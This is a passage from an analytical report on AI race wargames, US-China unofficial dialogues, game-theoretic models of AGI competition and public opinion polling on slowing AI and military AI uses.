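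In "Two Moonshots", China's decision to race is scripted, and no Chinese team could accept or reject an American offer. The exercise therefore shows when American advisers would propose cooperation, but not whether China would agree.

Serving officials have also taken part in crisis exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior policymakers played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The players were close to the people who would decide in a real crisis, but the exercises were about misuse rather than a race between great powers.

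### Americans and Chinese at the same table

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put Chinese and American players on opposing teams in an AI race. The closest is role-play in an unofficial dialogue, which a former senior American official described to DefenseScoop (2024). Participants worked through cases such as a weapon hitting the other country's plane and killing its pilot. They called the countries "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land" so that nobody had to defend their own government. The official said that the Chinese side liked to begin with broad principles, and that the scenarios showed principles alone would not help the two militaries in a real incident.

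The former officials and experts in the unofficial dialogue of October 2025 also agreed on recommendations, including some on chips and communication between the governments (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025)). This shows that informed people from both sides can settle on a text. But they were talking off the record, had no secret programmes to hide and would lose nothing if the other side cheated, so the dialogue was a much easier test than a game with rival teams.

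### Against the models and the diplomatic record

The exercises partly support the gloomier models. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but in the basic model they sabotage each other. In the Intelligence Rising exercise, governments that fell behind sometimes went further and attacked. But the models usually treat each country as a single player, and the exercises suggest that a government may not know how little safety work its own companies are doing. If that happened in reality, a promise between presidents would be less reliable.

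Real diplomacy has been calmer than the games, since the two governments agreed to talk about AI despite the chip controls. The games probably make escalation look more likely than it is, because they compress years of rivalry into a few hours and need a crisis to keep players engaged. But neither government has yet faced a rival that seems about to reach superintelligence, which is the situation the games simulate.

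Polls match the diplomatic record most closely where governments give up the least by showing restraint. Large majorities of Americans want human control over AI, and the US and Chinese governments have both endorsed human control over nuclear weapons. American policy has gone against the majority on slowing AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet he continued to oppose a slowdown. This may be partly because his own party is less convinced, since only 41% of Republicans in the CBS poll wanted companies to slow down or stop.

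Public opinion may do little to restrain military AI either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that differed in lethality and human control. Respondents did not oppose these uses in principle, and those who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of them. The survey does not establish why, but people who think AI is dangerous may also want their own side to have it, much as states in a security dilemma arm themselves out of fear.
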